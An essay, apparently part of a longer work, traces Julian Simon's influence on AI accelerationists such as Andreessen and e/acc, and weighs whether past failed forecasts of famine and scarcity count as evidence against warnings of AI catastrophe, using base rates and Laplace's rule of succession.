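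Karpf's best objection is that neither Regis nor Simon allowed for the possibility that environmental laws had worked. American air and water got cleaner in the 1980s and 1990s, after Congress had passed the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. The hole in the ozone layer stopped growing after governments signed a treaty. When a danger recedes after the government acts on a warning, that hardly proves that the people who gave the warning were frauds. The objection seems right about pollution, on which Simon himself was less confident. It does not rescue Ehrlich's prediction about metal prices, since no law made tin cheaper.

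Karpf reports that Kevin Kelly, Wired's executive editor, had long admired Simon's bet with Ehrlich, and in 1995 Kelly arranged one of his own. While interviewing Kirkpatrick Sale, who had written a sympathetic book about the Luddites, Kelly pressed him to name a date for the collapse of industrial society. Sale blurted out 2020. Kelly bet him $1,000 that by 2020 the world would not be even close to a combination of currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and environmental disasters. An editor who had worked with both men gave Sale the point on the environment but awarded Kelly the bet. Karpf thinks this reading was harsh on Sale, because Kelly had said he was betting on his optimism, and Karpf doesn't believe the world of 2020 lived up to it.

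Kelly's bet extended Simon's method from the question of whether metals would become more expensive to whether technological civilisation would collapse. This second question is much closer to the one people now ask about AI, but it is also much harder to settle with price data.

Karpf then claims that the old Wired outlook survives among the technology elite, and names Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel. He bases this on resemblance and does not trace what any of them read. Musk is an awkward example because he signed the pause letter. The claim fits Andreessen better, because he names Kelly and Wired co-founder Louis Rossetto among his influences.

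Not everyone who wrote for Wired or read it shared the outlook. In April 2000 the magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who, as *The Invisible Future* points out, was no Luddite. On the Extropians' list, a member called cyberedward (1997), in *Julian Simon, Environmental Contrarian*, found the profile "chock full of non sequiturs", citing dirty air in Phoenix and farmland lost to housing around Philadelphia. CurtAdams (1997) replied that things could be getting worse in one place and better overall, and that smog had become exceptional where he lived in southern California. In a letter to Regis, cyberedward also objected that Simon cared only about human beings, a criticism that is harder to answer with statistics.

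### Lomborg and Ridley

The profile's most important reader was probably Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish statistician and former member of Greenpeace. The Foundation for Economic Education's website quotes his account of leafing through Wired in a Los Angeles bookshop in 1997 and coming across Simon's claim that much of what people believe about the environment rests on preconceptions and poor statistics. He assumed he could refute this. According to the British science writer Matt Ridley, Lomborg set his students to work on it, and after a term they concluded that Simon was right. The result was Lomborg's bestseller *The Skeptical Environmentalist*.

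This link is the best documented, because Lomborg says what he read, when he read it and how it changed his mind. His wording is further evidence, since he used Regis's word, "litany", for the bad news that everyone has heard over and over.

Lomborg did not want to be called a disciple, however. He complained to the environmental journalist Fred Pearce, in the interview *The naive optimist* (2001), that "With Simon, the politics comes first". He wanted cuts in fine particles from diesel engines, and was glad that groups like Greenpeace existed. He opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, expecting solar power to replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century anyway. Pearce asked who would have invested in renewable energy without expecting legal limits on fossil fuels. Lomborg wasn't sure, but thought that someone would have. Pearce's question resembles Karpf's objection to Regis.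 Warnings and regulations may help solve problems, and if so, it is a mistake to credit ingenuity alone.

Simon's followers claimed Lomborg as one of their own, even though he had meant to show that Simon was wrong. Terry Anderson, an economist at the Property and Environment Research Center (PERC) in Montana, thanked him in print for "resurrecting the Simon tradition". Anderson and his colleagues had worried that the tradition would die with Simon, so they raised money for Julian Simon fellowships, which began in 2000. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives an annual award in Simon's name. CEI's *Julian Simon Fellows* lists Ridley as the winner in 2012 and the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey in 2013. Both appeared on Andreessen's list a decade later.

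Ridley had praised Lomborg's book on its back cover, and in 2010 he published *The Rational Optimist*. That December, in the Five Books interview *The best books on Technology and Optimism*, he described Simon as "really the god of this subject". He also said that Ehrlich had proposed the bet, when in fact Simon had.

Accepting the award in 2012, Ridley said he was following in the footsteps of Simon, Lomborg and Ronald Bailey, among others (*Against Eco-pessimism*, Ridley 2015). He said he could think of no significant fact or prediction on which Simon had turned out to be badly wrong, which is too generous given the price data. But he disagreed with Simon's view that more people meant more invention, and thought Simon sometimes entertained the idea that a larger population is more likely to include a genius. Ridley thought that how well people communicated mattered more than how many there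 were. He argued that most inventions combine existing ideas, so people need to meet, trade and specialise, which is how small places such as Athens, Genoa and Holland could lead the world.

Ridley moderated this a little when challenged. In a comment published with Econlib's *Ridley Replies* (2012), he said he had never denied a link between population and innovation. His point was that as the population grows, sheer numbers would matter less and less compared with how well people are connected. This improves on Simon's argument because it helps explain why populous China was poor for so long, which population size alone does not. It also made the argument easier to apply to technology, because a network can spread ideas faster even if the population doesn't grow.

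Ridley has since given much the same answer about AI. In the Hoover Institution's *Lord Matt Ridley Gives Us Reasons to Be Cheerful*, an interviewer asked him whether automation and AI might end the long rise in living standards. He replied that he was hugely optimistic about what people could achieve by 2050 if exchange and specialisation flourished, but increasingly pessimistic about how much of it would happen.

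### From overpopulation to AI

The accelerationists do not seem to have taken their case from Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, though he looks like the obvious link between the two debates. His *Enlightenment Now* (2018) charts long-run improvements in health, wealth and safety, and its chapter on existential threats dismisses the fear of runaway AI. But Andreessen neither quotes Pinker nor lists him among his influences, and the similarity between their arguments is not enough to show that he drew on Pinker.

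Bailey is a better candidate. In 2012 Ridley named him as one of Simon's followers, and Bailey wrote against the AI pause in 2023 and against Ehrlich in 2026. He had already been making Simon's argument for years when he turned to AI.

Marian Tupy had, in a sense, done the same. His website, Human Progress, has a newsletter called Doomslayer. In the spring of 2023 the site republished an essay that compared Yudkowsky with Ehrlich, and a note at the top credits the essay to Pessimists Archive (Human Progress, 2023). Louis Anslow curates the archive, which Faster, Please!'s *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?* describes as a project exploring technophobia throughout history. It collects old fears about new inventions, so it usually covers technology rather than resources.

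Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) came out in the same week as Yudkowsky's article in TIME. It includes the sentence "People are not burdens; we can innovate out of resource scarcity", which is Simon's thesis, but it never mentions Simon. Whoever wrote it may have read him or picked up the idea from people who had, which was easy to do by 2023. Years earlier, Crooked Timber, an academic blog, had observed that anyone who publicly raised the possibility of resource shortages was almost certain to hear about the bet. It quoted a blogger, Jim Henley, who explained why right-leaning technophiles distrust scientific pessimism: "We saw Julian Simon win the Great Dispute of the 1970s". People who think this way can cite Simon's victory against a new set of pessimists without having read his economics.

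Andreessen also drew on Pessimists Archive. In "Why AI Will Save the World", which his firm a16z published in June 2023, he thanked "the fine folks at Pessimists Archive" for documenting earlier moral panics about technology and argued that the fear of AI fits the pattern, though he conceded that a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. So there is a documented route from Simon's subject to Andreessen's. A writer at Pessimists Archive compared AI fears with the population scare, Simon's followers republished the comparison, and Andreessen relied on the archive a few months later. However, there is no evidence that Andreessen had read the essay that made the comparison.

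In the same article, Andreessen divides the supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle coined those terms well before he held one of PERC's Julian Simon fellowships, so the connection is evidence of a common circle of free-market economists and not of Simon's influence.

### The manifesto's sources

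Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, made the connection to Simon explicit. The second of its three epigraphs is a passage by Tupy about how living standards began to rise rapidly in the eighteenth century. Further on, Andreessen writes that people are the ultimate resource and credits Simon with the idea. He ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", offered "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". The list includes Simon, Ridley, Tupy, McCloskey, Kelly and Pessimists Archive, but not Lomborg or Pinker.

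The list is limited evidence of influence because Andreessen doesn't explain what he took from whom, and his saints include Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Rand's novel, Simon, and the libertarian economist David Friedman were also among More's ten recommendations in 1996. But Andreessen leaves out More, Moravec and Regis, so the overlap probably reflects what libertarian technologists tend to read rather than a debt to the Extropians. The passages where he credits someone with a particular idea are better evidence.

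| Claim in the manifesto | Person credited |
|---|---|
| Markets and technology together form an engine of endless growth | Nick Land |
| Technological advances speed up further advances | Ray Kurzweil |
| Central planners lack the knowledge to run an economy | Friedrich Hayek |
| More people bring more ideas and more technology | Julian Simon |
| People have a duty to be optimistic | David Deutsch |
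| Slowing AI down will cost lives | Nobody |

Andreessen's reasons for acceleration come from Land and Kurzweil. From Land, a British philosopher who wrote a founding text of accelerationism, he takes the "techno-capital machine", Land's term for markets and technology driving each other upward. He then defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to ensure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true. He cites Simon later, in a passage on abundance, where he hopes that the Earth's population can grow to 50 billion or more. He uses Simon to describe what technology is for and to argue that a larger population will produce more technology, but not to show that AI is safe or that its development should speed up.

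Andreessen contradicts Simon at one point early in the manifesto, where he writes that the use of natural resources "has sharp limits, both real and political" and concludes that only technology can keep growth going for ever. Simon never conceded such limits. Andreessen could perhaps reply that technology removes them, and elsewhere he says it can solve any material problem. This claim is stronger than Simon's, since Simon denied that people can solve every problem in the form in which they first meet it. It is closer to the view of Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that, with the right knowledge, people can solve any problem unless the laws of nature forbid it.

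Andreessen's account of his enemies draws more clearly on Simon's quarrel with the environmentalists. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that has gone on for six decades under various names, including "existential risk", "sustainability" and "the limits of growth". That puts its start in the early 1960s, when Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her attack on pesticides. For Andreessen, the people who worry about AI are the same opponents that Simon faced, under a new name. This is where he most clearly treats the AI debate as a continuation of the population debate, but he asserts the connection without arguing for it. Yudkowsky is a good counterexample. He came to fear AI after years on the Extropians' email list, among people who wanted to abolish limits to growth, and he did not need to borrow the idea from environmentalists.

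Simon's admirers quickly recognised his ideas in the manifesto. Four days after it appeared, Robert Bradley (2023) wrote in *“The Techno-Optimist Manifesto” (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)*, on the blog MasterResource, that it "draws upon the Julian Simon tradition of free minds and free markets". He welcomed Andreessen as a powerful new ally against climate policy. But as his title suggests, he read the manifesto as a contribution to the energy debate. He reprinted its sections on energy and markets and left out the one on intelligence, which contains the claims about AI. His judgement is fair for the sections he reprinted, but it is little help in understanding the rest.

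The economics blogger Noah Smith reached similar conclusions, but there is no sign that he got them from Simon. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published on his blog Noahpinion, he welcomes Andreessen's manifesto as "extropian enthusiasm" but gives a rather different argument. Smith thinks that a lot is left to discover because inventors keep only a small part of the benefit of their discoveries, so society does too little research and governments should fund more. He also defends some of the things that Andreessen lists as enemies. He argues that government programmes and the laboratories of big monopolies have produced important inventions, and that a competent bureaucracy could approve new projects quickly. Simon, who relied on profit to motivate inventors, would have disliked much of this.

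### Effective accelerationism without Simon

Effective accelerationism is older than Andreessen's writing on AI, and its origins have little to do with resource economics. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), never mentions Simon. It begins with the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter adapts to capture energy, then turns to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection. A footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

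E/acc's social origins were also different, and didn't involve Ehrlich or the Club of Rome. According to Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, e/acc grew out of late-night voice chats on Twitter during the pandemic, among engineers frustrated with their jobs at large technology companies. They resented the companies' bureaucracy and the public criticism that had made many of their colleagues ashamed of the industry. Beff Jezos, the movement's founder, recalled wanting an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". Its chief adversaries were AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

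The founders of e/acc still share Simon's preference for competition over central control. But Simon, More and Andreessen all borrowed heavily from Hayek, who argued against central planning decades before Simon or the e/acc founders did, so their agreement about markets is not evidence that the later writers learned it from Simon. Simon's distinctive contributions were the claim that people more than replace the resources they use and the long price series he collected to prove it, and the e/acc notes include neither.

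The evidence that writers on AI drew on Simon is strongest for one of his four premises, the one about failed prophecy. Bailey himself brought it into the AI debate, and the comparison between Yudkowsky and Ehrlich makes little sense without the story of Ehrlich's defeat. Andreessen also credits Simon with the belief that more minds produce more solutions, but only as it applies to people. Simon and the accelerationists seem more likely to have each drawn their confidence in free institutions from Hayek. Simon and Andreessen both complain about the harm done by restraint, but Andreessen credits nobody when he counts the lives that a slower AI would fail to save, and he could have written that passage if *The Ultimate Resource* had never existed. e/acc as a whole could also have arisen without the book. Without Simon, the accelerationists would have lacked their favourite historical example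 and a good slogan about people, but they would probably still have had their reasons for wanting AI sooner.

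## Failed forecasts of ruin as evidence about AI

Many AI-risk sceptics reason that because the people who forecast famine and scarcity in the 1970s were wrong, the people who now forecast an AI catastrophe are probably wrong too. The failed forecasts are a reasonable place to start, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Even after 50 failed warnings, a simple calculation gives the next one about a 2 percent chance of being right, which is far too high to ignore if the warning is about human extinction. To justify a much lower estimate, a sceptic needs a reason to think that AI in particular is safe, as Simon had a reason to think that copper would not run out. Some sceptics offer such a reason, but many cite only the failed forecasts.

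### The lists of failures

Steven Pinker gives the most careful list of feared catastrophes in an essay for the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, adapted from *Enlightenment Now*. It covers decades of dread about overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war, then newer fears such as AI that turns people into raw materials. His main example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and in the 1990s computer scientists warned that these programs would read 2000 as 1900 and crash, shutting down banks and power plants. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs. Almost nothing happened, even in countries that had not prepared. Pinker thinks annihilation by AI is this century's version of the Y2K bug. But he writes that the Y2K panic does not mean every warning is a false alarm, and he counts nuclear war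 and climate change as real threats that are nowhere near solved.

Y2K is a less clear-cut example than Pinker suggests. Countries that spent little may have had fewer old programs to fix, and they probably benefited from repairs that American companies made to software used around the world. The danger was also unusually easy to test for, since an engineer could set a computer's clock to just before midnight and see whether anything failed. There is no equally simple test for whether an AI much more capable than people would stay under control.

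In his 2023 article against the pause, Ronald Bailey lists four forecasts of disaster. The philosopher Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that nuclear weapons made the odds about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Ehrlich predicted famines. S. Dillon Ripley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, forecast in 1970 that three-quarters of animal species would be extinct before 2000. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell forecast that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction. Bailey concludes only that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt".

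In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. He recommends a history of the Simon–Ehrlich bet to readers who want more examples, and declines to discuss whether the warnings about AI are right, "since they are not".

Two of Lewis's examples fit his argument badly. He accepts that nuclear war once posed a real existential threat, so at least one of these fears had a basis. He also counts as a failure a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. But that figure includes only reported deaths, and the true toll was probably much higher. Even if it wasn't, the pundit deserves some credit for warning of a deadly pandemic in 2019.

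Ehrlich's death in March 2026 was an obvious occasion to compare him with the AI pessimists, but three of the harshest obituaries did not mention AI. Bailey wrote one for Reason, though he had made the comparison himself three years earlier. Ridley wrote another, *Ehrlich's anti-human legacy*, and Michael Fumento wrote the third for RealClearMarkets.

The comparison returned when AI was in the news. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within two weeks, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed his warning above quotations from the climate activist Greta Thunberg and from Ehrlich. Thomas (2026), in *Will AI cause Doomsday?*, asked whether AI deserved as much worry as past doomsday scares. The political scientist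 John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, treated AI as the latest in a series of alarms that ran from chemical weapons through the Cold War to terrorism. People arguing about AI often seem to bring up Ehrlich, more so than people writing about Ehrlich bring up AI.

These lists mix different kinds of statement. Issues & Insights shortened Coxon's warning to "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", omitting that he was describing what other people believe. Ehrlich, quoted in the same editorial, flatly predicted that 100 to 200 million people a year "will be starving to death", and he was wrong once the decade ended without the famines. Humanity's survival to 2030 would not show that Coxon was wrong to say AI *could* kill everyone by then.

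Andreessen's manifesto goes furthest in merging the two warnings, since it presents "existential risk" and "the limits of growth" as names for a single campaign against technology. That puts them in one reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. If Andreessen were right, every failed forecast of the 1970s would count directly against the AI warnings. But even if the same people had raised both alarms, the dangers could still be quite different.

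People who say that the doomsayers are always wrong usually mean some mixture of three arguments:

- Past forecasts of ruin failed, so this one probably will too.
- People are prone to alarm, so the fact that many of them are alarmed about AI is weak evidence of danger.
- AI pessimists will never admit that events have proved them wrong, so nobody should take their forecast seriously.

The 2023 essay by Pessimists Archive that compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich makes all three in about a page.

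### Ehrlich and Yudkowsky

The essay opens with the line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", then reveals that Ehrlich said it, not Yudkowsky. The two men are alike in some respects. Both became famous for extreme confidence in a terrible outcome, associated with respected scientists, and wanted governments to use force to prevent what they feared. Pessimists Archive also calls both men fatalists who think there is nothing to do but wait for death, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint, a few paragraphs later, about the drastic measures they proposed.

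Ehrlich's forecast went wrong early and visibly. He said in 1970 that American life expectancy would fall to 42 by 1980. He also expected famine on a scale the world had never seen, but Ridley reports that major famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and only 1.1 million in the 2010s, when the population was more than twice as large. Yudkowsky predicts that AI will become much more capable than people and will then kill everyone. Fast progress on the first part does not confirm the second, but events so far have not contradicted his forecast in the way that growing harvests contradicted Ehrlich's.

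Ben Recht, a computer scientist who teaches a seminar on forecasting, would give the AI pessimists no credit for their accurate forecasts. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026) he connects Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth* to today's forecasts of AI doom, all of which extend an exponential curve until disaster follows. He argues that the AI forecasters get things right because they write down what technology companies already plan to build, so their scenarios are "design documents, not forecasts". He may be right that this took little foresight, but it weakens the comparison with Ehrlich. Nobody was spending trillions of dollars to cause the famines that Ehrlich predicted, whereas if rich companies are trying to build what the AI pessimists fear, it is more likely to exist.

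### What fifty failures are worth

One way to turn a record of failures into a probability is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If people have given *n* warnings and *s* of them came true, the estimated chance that the next will come true is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If none of 50 warnings came true, the rule gives the next one a 1/52 chance, or about 1.9 percent. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one warning that came true and one that didn't. The rule follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every success rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. It is useful in practice because it never gives an event zero probability just because it hasn't happened yet.

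The number 50 is only an illustration, since nobody has a complete list of warnings. The answer depends heavily on the choice of reference class.

| Past cases | Number of cases | Came true | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that could kill everyone, if nuclear weapons are the only one | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| The forecasts on Bailey's list | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Forecasts of mass death, if three were correct | 50 | 3 | 7.7% |
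| Forecasts of ruin, if none was correct | 50 | 0 | 1.9% |
| The same, with 450 religious prophecies added | 500 | 0 | 0.2% |

The figure of 33 percent is not credible, because with so few cases the two imaginary ones largely determine the result. They affect even the 1.9 percent, which would fall to about 1 percent if half an imaginary case of each kind were added instead, another standard choice. But the larger differences in the table come from deciding what AI resembles, which the rule cannot determine. Lewis considers nuclear weapons the only technology yet built that could cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI is the second would put it in the top row, while someone who thinks the fear of AI is a new religion would put it in the bottom one.

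Even a single forecast can be hard to judge true or false. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's people. Both Palladium and Mueller treat Baldwin's warning as a failure because civilisation survived. The blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks AI is dangerous, lists the same war on Astral Codex Ten as a case in which a prophecy of mass death came true.

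The rule also assumes that each case is separate evidence, which is often false. Ehrlich predicted mass starvation, dying oceans and shorter American lives, and said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. A list could count these as four failures, but they all came from his theory of what population growth and pollution would do, so they tended to fail together when the theory failed. The list also could not include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

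If 2 percent is about right, though, a one-in-52 chance of human extinction is equivalent, on average, to about 160 million deaths in a population of 8.3 billion. Few people would dismiss such a risk from an ordinary industry, though whether it justified a particular policy would depend on what the policy cost and whether it worked. To bring the estimate down to one in a million by this method, sceptics would need about a million failed warnings.

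The disagreement between sceptics and pessimists may therefore be narrower than their tone suggests. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. That is at least five times the figure from Laplace's rule, but anyone who believed either number would want to know much more about the danger. People in the industry call such an estimate a "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that no scientific method can establish the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation.

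A base rate is only the starting point for an estimate. Suppose the evidence about AI, taken together, is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Odds of 1 to 51 then become 10 to 51, or a probability of about 16 percent. If the evidence points equally strongly the other way, the probability falls to 0.2 percent. Most of the disagreement should be about this evidence, which a list of failed prophecies does not include.

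After ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet against rapid improvement. He reasoned in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. Within months, by his own account, GPT-4 got an A on one of his midterms. His base rate may be accurate for new technologies in general, but AI turned out to be one of the exceptions.

### Choosing the examples

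Alexander objects that anyone can write such a list. In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he answers a thread arguing that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. He compares this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

He then tries to find a better argument behind it. Perhaps the idea is that most technologies turn out well, but people make the same argument about overpopulation, which isn't a technology. Perhaps it is that the world never ends, but overpopulation forecasters didn't predict that everyone would die. A single false alarm does refute the view that every warning comes true, but hardly anybody holds that view.

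The most useful part of Alexander's essay concerns how people find their examples. If someone who wants Russia to win a war reports that it has good tanks, the listener learns very little, because any partisan could find something that Russia does well. The same fact would tell the listener a little more if it came from someone who had picked a topic at random. Bailey was looking for failed prophecies, so it isn't surprising that he found four. Alexander could match each with a danger that people took too lightly, such as tobacco or lead in petrol, but neither list would show which mistake is more common. He admits that his own side selects examples this way too. People worried about AI like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

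Sceptics can fairly reply that the counterexamples are cherry-picked too. They need only claim that people tend to exaggerate new dangers, and a few exceptions cannot refute a tendency. The exceptions also mostly involve smaller harms. Smoking killed a great many people without threatening the species, and some pessimists who proved right had predicted only that a new invention would weaken an old skill, as books weakened the habit of memorising.

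To settle this, someone would have to collect an unbiased sample, perhaps by taking every serious warning published in certain years and checking what happened after each. Alexander thinks that insisting on such a survey would eliminate most public argument. He is probably right, but without one nobody knows the base rate, and the 2 percent figure is calculated from a guess.

### A reason for the failures

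Simon both cited the record of failed scarcity forecasts and explained it, arguing that high prices lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. His explanation also makes clear which cases are comparable. Copper, oil and wheat all have prices and substitutes, so a failed forecast about one is some evidence about the others. It is much less clear why a failed forecast about any of them would be evidence about a machine that might resist control.

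Pinker cites the record of failed forecasts against AI pessimists, but he also gives separate reasons for doubting their predictions. He attributes the failure of the depletion forecasts to technology and markets, in nearly the same terms as Simon. For AI, he argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people clever enough to build an advanced AI system would not be foolish enough to hand it control without testing it. These claims about AI might be wrong, but they don't depend on whether earlier forecasts about resources failed.

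Pessimists Archive offers a partial explanation. Yudkowsky had compared people fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing a powerful chess program. The essay replies that a machine can practise chess millions of times because the game has fixed limits and is easy to simulate, unlike the real world. It adds that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns. Bailey's argument relies on trial and error. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it is too early to design controls for future AIs because nobody knows yet how they will fail. Lewis gives no comparable reason to think AI itself is safe.

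Mueller recalls that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. Mueller takes Morgenthau's error as support for a New York Times editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If the forecast failed for that reason, the lesson for AI is that restraint works, which is awkward for accelerationists. Palladium similarly concedes that most wealthy countries made cleaning up pollution compulsory in the 1970s.

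In 2016 Caplan listed AI among several disasters he considered unlikely, and asked people who feared only some of them why those nightmares were "so much more compelling" than the rest. Yudkowsky replied with a series of statements and asked which of them Caplan denied (Caplan, 2016). One was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. Caplan's challenge was a good one, and Yudkowsky gave the right kind of answer, because people can examine each of his statements without deciding which past scares AI resembles.

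### The psychology of alarm

Sceptics also have theories about why people believe in doom. Pessimists Archive says that millions of years of evolution taught people to see disaster where there is none. Pinker points out that vivid scenarios feel probable, that bad news is memorable, and that people take commentators who spread fear seriously and consider calmer ones naive. Lewis thinks frightening stories attract larger audiences. An essay for the Social Science Research Council treats warnings of an AI apocalypse as expressing repressed ancient anxieties, and therefore as being of less interest to policymakers.

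This is probably partly right, but the evolutionary version doesn't fit the history well. According to Palladium, the Industrial Revolution produced no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation. In the 1860s intellectuals worried that Britain's coal would run out, but the public barely noticed. The popular fear began abruptly after the First World War, when people had seen what industrial weapons could do. If evolution were the main cause, the fear should have appeared much earlier. People seem to have become alarmed about technology when they had some reason to be, even if they then overreacted.

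A bias towards alarm would make people's alarm weaker evidence of danger, but it would not be evidence of safety. If a smoke detector goes off just as often without a fire as with one, the noise is no evidence either way, and the household has to go and look. Similarly, someone who decides that the AI pessimists are just anxious people should ignore their anxiety and examine their arguments.

People also have the opposite bias. Alexander notes that they often ignore problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. Nobody has shown which bias is stronger in the case of AI. And if a bias towards alarm explains why the old forecasts failed, sceptics who cite both the bias and the failures are largely counting the same evidence twice.

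A more cynical theory is that talk of doom is a kind of advertising. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx considers such talk a science-fiction story that makes AI companies' products look powerful. Wennerberg presumes that the researchers mean what they say. He seems right, at least about Yudkowsky, who is not selling AI and wants the industry shut down. But sincere people can still be wrong, and Ehrlich appears to have been sincere.

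### Forecasts that nobody can refute

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been fundamentally wrong. Ridley recalls that in 2023 Ehrlich conceded some mistakes but "no basic ones". Ridley and Fumento were both indignant when The New York Times called his predictions "premature" in its obituary, and with good reason. His forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s was wrong once the decade had passed without it. Fumento complains in RealClearMarkets that Ehrlich changed the subject as his deadlines passed, from starvation to climate and the loss of species. The Spectator Australia's *Paul Ehrlich's bad ideas won't go away* (2026) jokes that changing the subject like this is the one agreeable thing about being a Malthusian.

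Pessimists Archive expects the same from Yudkowsky. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asking how many years the world has to go on not ending before someone admits that the reason for predicting its end was wrong. Yudkowsky makes that question hard to answer. He once gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, a forecast that would not be clearly refuted even if they all did. Palladium observes that he avoids specific dates on principle, and that the most scrupulous pessimists talk only of possible scenarios, so that nobody can ever publicly prove them wrong.

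The complaint that AI pessimists' forecasts are too vague to refute conflicts with the argument from past failures. Ehrlich appears on lists of failed forecasts because he gave dates and numbers, which could be checked. If the complaint is right, the sceptics are estimating the AI pessimists' chance of being right from the record of people who made a different sort of claim.

Survival is also weak evidence against a forecast that gave ruin a low probability. Mueller jokes that if AI has not wiped out humanity in ten years, people who put the risk at 10 percent will announce that they were 90 percent right. If a pessimist puts the risk at 10 percent and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent, they give survival probabilities of 90 percent and 99.9 percent, so survival favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.11. A forecaster who had been 99 percent sure of disaster would lose to the same sceptic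 by a factor of about 100. Russell, who gave humanity one chance in four, loses by a factor of about four, so Bailey is rather harsh to list him as a failed prophet alongside Ehrlich.

A single forecast of a 10 percent chance of disaster is nearly impossible to discredit, but a large collection of them would be easier to discredit. If pessimists had given each of 50 unrelated disasters a 10 percent chance, and those estimates were correct, the chance that none would happen would be about half a percent. Earlier pessimists seldom gave probabilities, so most of their forecasts can't be tested this way.

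Some of today's pessimists have made forecasts that are easier to test than Mueller acknowledges. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted by Wennerberg, wrote that there was maybe a 20 percent chance that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from what people intended) would leave his readers dead, enslaved or caught up in the chaos. If life goes on normally until the end of 2027, that will count against Shlegeris a little. It would count much more if he repeated the forecast every year and nothing happened. Yudkowsky's claim that AI has a 99.5 percent chance of killing him also has a time limit, which is his own lifespan. It would count heavily against him if he reached old age and died of something else.

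### Betting on the end of the world

Simon would have asked the pessimists to bet. His wager with Ehrlich worked because metal prices are public and both men could expect to collect if they won. This kind of bet doesn't work for human extinction, because a pessimist who won could not collect.

Caplan's partial solution was for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 he sent Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, which Caplan (2017) published in full, he wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, even if AI has killed nearly everyone. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under human control to end the world.

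The bet is weak evidence of what either man believes. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a real return of 5.5 percent a year, and Caplan described the wager as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the publicity it was just a loan. Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he had asked, as a joke, to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view.

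If both men had cared only about the money and could have earned 2 percent a year after inflation elsewhere, Caplan's $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030. Caplan would therefore have gained from the bet, on average, only if the chance of being repaid $200 was above about 65 percent. Yudkowsky would have expected to gain only if he put the risk of extinction by 2030 above about 35 percent. Someone who put it at 10 percent should have turned the bet down, even though a 10 percent risk of extinction is a reason to worry.

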